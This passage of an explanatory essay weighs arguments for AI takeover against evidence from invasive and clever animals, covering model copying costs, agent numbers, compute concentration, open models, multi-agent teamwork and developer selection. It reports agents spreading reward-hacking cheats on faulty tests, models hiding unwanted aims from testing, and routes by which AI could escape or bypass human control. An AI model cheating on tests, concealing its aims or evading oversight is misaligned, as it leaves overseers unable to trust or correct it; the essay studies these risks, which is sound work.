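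Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view. They titled their chapter on such a conflict "We'd Lose", and its supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI a "dicey affair". The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and don't try to forecast beyond a world where AI is advanced but falls short of it. The animal evidence favours their side if AI stays close to the human level, but it offers little reassurance if the gap becomes as wide as the one between people and fieldmice.

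### Takeover arguments that don't need animals

Several other arguments for AI takeover don't use the gorilla comparison. One, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), starts with people building systems that pursue goals and the difficulty of making those goals compatible with human welfare. The argument is that developers will make the systems highly competent, and the systems will therefore "gain the power to achieve their goals". The animal evidence is still relevant to this step from competence to power. The AI Impacts wiki lists the objection that greater competence may not outweigh every other form of power, and the evidence from Argentine ants and grey squirrels modestly supports it.

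Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* relies less on superior intelligence. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities in research and planning and that, for whatever reason, they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He thinks people would be in trouble even then. The evidence against the any-edge reading doesn't count against an argument from numbers and coordination. If anything, the ant evidence makes that argument more plausible, because the ants displaced stronger rivals in much the same way.

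Other arguments don't depend on AI outwitting people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* mentions the second species argument but starts instead from AI replacing human labour in valuable fields, which could transform society very quickly. People might then lose influence because nobody needs their work.

People could also use AI against one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that solving one problem can worsen the other, because an AI system that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to operators who want to seize it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies,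 which threatens humanity without putting anyone in control.

Finally, people might hand over control voluntarily. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China would encourage both countries to cut corners on safety and automate military decisions, possibly including the launch of nuclear weapons. A government that fears falling behind could give an AI system authority over such decisions before anyone knew whether it was more intelligent than the generals it replaced.

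## Which biological limits apply to AI systems

Clever animals seldom dominate the species around them. Large brains tend to make them slow to breed and few in number, and rivals often win because they are heavier, have better immunity or cooperate more closely. AI systems escape some of these limits but face others that no wild animal does, because people build them, power them and decide which versions to keep.

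### Copying a mind instead of growing one

Every large-brained animal has to grow its own brain, which uses energy and delays breeding. The equivalent for a language model is training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They only have to do this once, because anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, and each copy immediately works as well as the original.

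If training costs F, running one copy costs r, and n copies run, then

cost per copy = F ÷ n + r

Suppose training an AI system costs $1 billion. That adds $1,000 per copy if a million copies run, but only $10 if 100 million do. Animals can't share their development this way, because each one has to grow and learn from scratch. Slow reproduction, which explains much of why large-brained mammals are vulnerable, therefore doesn't limit AI.

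The cost of running an AI system resembles an animal's need for food, but for any given level of ability it is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by about 32% a quarter.

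It is uncertain how fast the price of AI performance is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that it falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Benchmark questions are also easier to price than open-ended work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work requires repeated attempts, checks and human approval, and expected its total price to fall much more slowly. Another reader asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses.

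The best systems remain expensive because developers keep spending more to get ahead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An AI system could hardly acquire one without being noticed. But if some fixed level of ability were enough to do great harm, falling prices would let more people and AI systems afford it every year. Defenders would get cheaper AI too, so falling prices are most dangerous where attacking is easier than defending.

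### How many copies run, and who can stop them

Among introduced birds, the number released predicted success more clearly than brain size did, partly because a large group can survive some bad luck. Software hardly needs this protection because one stored copy of a model can restart a population of millions, as long as there are computers to run it. For AI, more copies matter mainly because they can do more work.

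In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's hardware could soon run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They start with projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips factories can make. They convert these shipments into a number of chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

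With the best current models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents, because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These figures count hours, so they are a poor measure of quality. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including the two most capable by its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. Still, behaviour that is rare in each agent can be frequent across a large number of them. If each of 100 million agents had a one-in-a-million chance per day of trying to escape human control, about 100 would try every day.

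The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate it doubles about every five and a half months, faster than any large mammal can breed. But copies of an AI system compete for chips much as animals compete for food. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. To run more copies, an AI system would have to pay for computing power, steal it or persuade someone to provide it.

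Most AI hardware is in a few countries, which should make AI easier to shut down than rats are to exterminate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These two governments could in principle switch off most of it, but they would first have to notice the danger, agree that it was real and accept the economic loss.

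Switching off data centres would do little about models that people can run at home, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

AI systems might also break into other people's computers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. People can therefore limit the number of copies of the newest closed models fairly well, but they have little control over open models that are a year behind.

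### Shared knowledge and teamwork

Language models start with much of what people have written. They also don't lose skills when their group shrinks, the way the Polar Inuit did, because every copy has everything the original learned in training.

Copies can divide up large projects too. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped, but nobody told them how to organise themselves beyond that. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Earlier, dozens of agents directed by a researcher had needed 11 days. The first attempts on that project failed because the agents lost track of its progress and stopped working together effectively.

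The task suited a large team unusually well because a computer could check every step, the developers had split the route to the proof into 60 statements, and the agents started with 47 results from the earlier project. Less orderly cooperation is harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived equals with separate goals. This weakness may not last, because developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move beyond elaborate written instructions.

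Argentine ants displaced stronger rivals by cooperating on a vast scale, so the ability of AI systems to work in large teams makes a takeover more feasible. That ability makes a takeover more likely only if some of those teams work against people. The agents in the Fermat experiment were doing what the developers had asked.

But agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the shared record listed as accepted, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. Cheating spread in another experiment even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents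 who saw a cheat, 34% went on to cheat themselves.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats after three rounds to 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in the experiments that included it and reported the faulty test instead.

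The agents copied a method that worked, in some cases because they took its acceptance as permission. They did not conspire to do this. But people could lose control through habits that spread this way, without any agent planning it, and tests of single agents would miss the problem. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that training may be able to prevent it, though every task was a programming problem, and models may behave differently in other kinds of work.

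### Weight and disease

Heavier birds win most fights over food. An AI system has no body at all, but this is less of a disadvantage for it than low weight is for a bird, because physical strength has little to do with power in human societies. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. They add that an AI system could hack critical infrastructure, secretly influence political leaders or pay people to carry out tasks.

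Disease could give AI an advantage over people. Grey squirrels replaced red squirrels much faster where the greys carried a virus that killed reds but rarely harmed greys. A virus that infects people likewise cannot infect a computer program. Bengio and colleagues list designing biological weapons among the abilities that would make a loss of control more severe. AI systems are also vulnerable, because copies of a model share the same flaws and an attack that disables one may disable them all. As long as AI systems need people to keep the power on, killing those people would also destroy the AI.

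### Do AI systems need what people need?

Bengio and colleagues suggest invasive species as an analogy for advanced AI. A predator lives differently from its prey and will starve if it eats them all. An invasive species with large advantages can instead take over a native species' way of life, causing the native species to decline or disappear. They argue that companies are designing AI to take over the human way of life by building it to do work that people have traditionally done.

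Species compete when they need the same scarce things, which is different from being able to do the same things. An AI system that translates a letter may cost a human translator some income, but it doesn't need the food that income would have bought. Its earnings go to its owner, so how badly the translator fares depends largely on how people share the gains.

AI systems need some of the same resources as people, above all energy and land. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as the bodies of ten million people, at roughly 100 watts each. Data centres don't use food, but their use of shared resources can grow quickly. If AI used 1% of a fixed resource that people need, and its share doubled every year, it would be using more than half within six years. People could still stop the growth, unless AI systems had gained control of how the resource was allocated.

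The analogy also fits the most destructive invasions better than milder ones, such as the spread of introduced parrots in the United States. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by describing invaders with "significant structural advantages". Their other example, the extinctions that humans cause unintentionally, may be a better guide to AI. It requires only that one species has large projects and little reason to protect the other, even if the two live in different ways.

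### The case for mutual benefit

Species can also depend on each other. Fig trees rely on wasps to pollinate them, and the wasps can breed only inside figs. Each would die out without the other, so the partnership can last without either caring about the other. People and AI systems might depend on each other in a similar way, with people supplying power, chips and repairs, and AI supplying labour and knowledge.

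Trade between people and AI systems could benefit both even if AI became better than people at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do either 100 units of research or ten repairs, while a person can do one of either. The AI system gives up ten units of research for each repair it does, but the person gives up only one. If the person does a repair in return for five units of research, both gain.

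But comparative advantage protects people only if AI systems can't take what people have. If the land and energy that support one person were used to run a second AI system, that system would do ten repairs an hour, and the first system would no longer need to pay the person for one. Horses lost most of their farm jobs this way. They could pull a plough as well as ever, but tractors made better use of the farmer's land and money.

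Bengio and colleagues accept that people and AI could reach mutually beneficial agreements, but they think these would last only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because each can destroy the other. An AI system that puts its own survival first would probably break an agreement once it could do without people. This conclusion assumes the system has that goal, but the point about the balance of power applies more widely. The fig and the wasp are safe with each other because neither can replace its partner, but engineers are working hard to build machines that can replace people.

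### Dependence on human labour

For now, AI systems depend on people much more than wild animals do. Rats find their own food, but a model stops running if the power fails, and it relies on people to mine the metals, make the chips, build the data centres and repair the power lines. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research and development will advance less by 2030 than any digital work, though it also notes strong incentives to remove the bottleneck. If robots lag behind software in the same way, AI will need people for physical work for some time after it stops needing them for programming.

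An AI system could depend on people's labour without needing their consent, however. Workers at a power station seldom know who uses the electricity, and an AI system with money could hire people through ordinary companies. People could stop AI by withholding their labour only if enough of them recognised the danger and refused to work at the same time. Refusing would also do more harm as hospitals, banks and food suppliers came to rely on AI. Human dependence on AI could therefore weaken this safeguard well before robots make human labour unnecessary.

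### Selection by the makers

Developers decide which AI systems to keep, much as farmers decide which cattle breed. They retrain or withdraw models that behave badly, and customers stop using models that aren't useful. Thousands of years of selective breeding have made cattle docile, and no domestic animal has taken control of its owners.

Farmers bred cattle for meat, milk and obedience, not cleverness, and domestic pigs have smaller brains than wild boar. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately select for planning and problem-solving. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act more independently. So the selection that makes AI systems more obedient also favours the abilities that would make them dangerous if they disobeyed.

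Selection can also act only on what the breeder notices. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models have aims that their developers would reject, and that ten of those 100 hide their aims during testing. If the tests remove the other 90, ten of the remaining 910 models have unwanted aims. That is about 1%, down from 10%, but repeating the same tests won't remove the last ten. Rat poison similarly killed most rats but left those that could resist it. In experiments cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI systems have already used deception when it helped them reach a goal.

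People may also do less of the selecting. AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company proposes to measure the share of AI research and development that AI systems do, so that the public can follow the change.

Outsiders cannot fully check how much AI contributes to AI development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. People can still make the important decisions when AI use is heavy. A person who approves a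 new model still does the selecting, even if AI wrote most of the code, but the approval means less if that person can't check the work.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested that companies agree on limits based on several measurements and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measurement would be how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This could miss important gains, because models learn to write code and solve science problems in a later stage. Limits of this kind would keep people in charge of selection for longer, but only if companies kept to them.

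Human selection of AI systems will probably weaken before the systems' dependence on human labour does, because AI is taking over software research much faster than mining or construction. Between those two changes, AI systems could greatly influence what their successors are like, while people could still cut off their electricity.

### The factors side by side

The last column of the table is a judgement about each factor on its own, for AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones.

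| Factor | Animal finding | Does it carry over to AI? | Effect on the chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breeding | Large-brained mammals recover slowly from losses | No, copying a trained model is quick and cheap | Raises it |
| Running costs | Large brains need a lot of energy | Yes, but the price of a given ability is falling fast | Lowers it, but less each year |
| Numbers | Release size predicts establishment better than brain size does | Partly, since one stored copy can restart a population but each running copy needs chips | Raises it, especially for open models |
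| Shared knowledge | Cumulative culture helped make humans dominant | Yes, models start with much of what people have written | Raises it |
| Cooperation | Argentine ants displace stronger rivals | Yes for well-defined tasks, less so among equals with separate goals | Raises it |
| Body size | Heavier species usually win fights | Only partly, since AI can act through people and machines | Lowers it slightly |
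| Disease | Squirrelpox speeds up the replacement of red squirrels | Yes, human diseases can't infect AI | Raises it once AI no longer needs people |
| Overlapping needs | Species compete when they need the same scarce things | Partly, since AI needs energy and land but not food | Raises it as AI uses more |
| Mutual benefit | Partners that can't replace each other have reason to keep cooperating | Yes, while AI can't replace people | Lowers it for now |
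| Dependence on people | Domestic animals rely on their owners | Yes, for chips, power and repairs | Lowers it until AI can replace human labour |
| Selection by people | Farmers have bred docile animals | Partly, since developers also select for ability and may miss hidden aims | Lowers it, but less as AI does more of the research |
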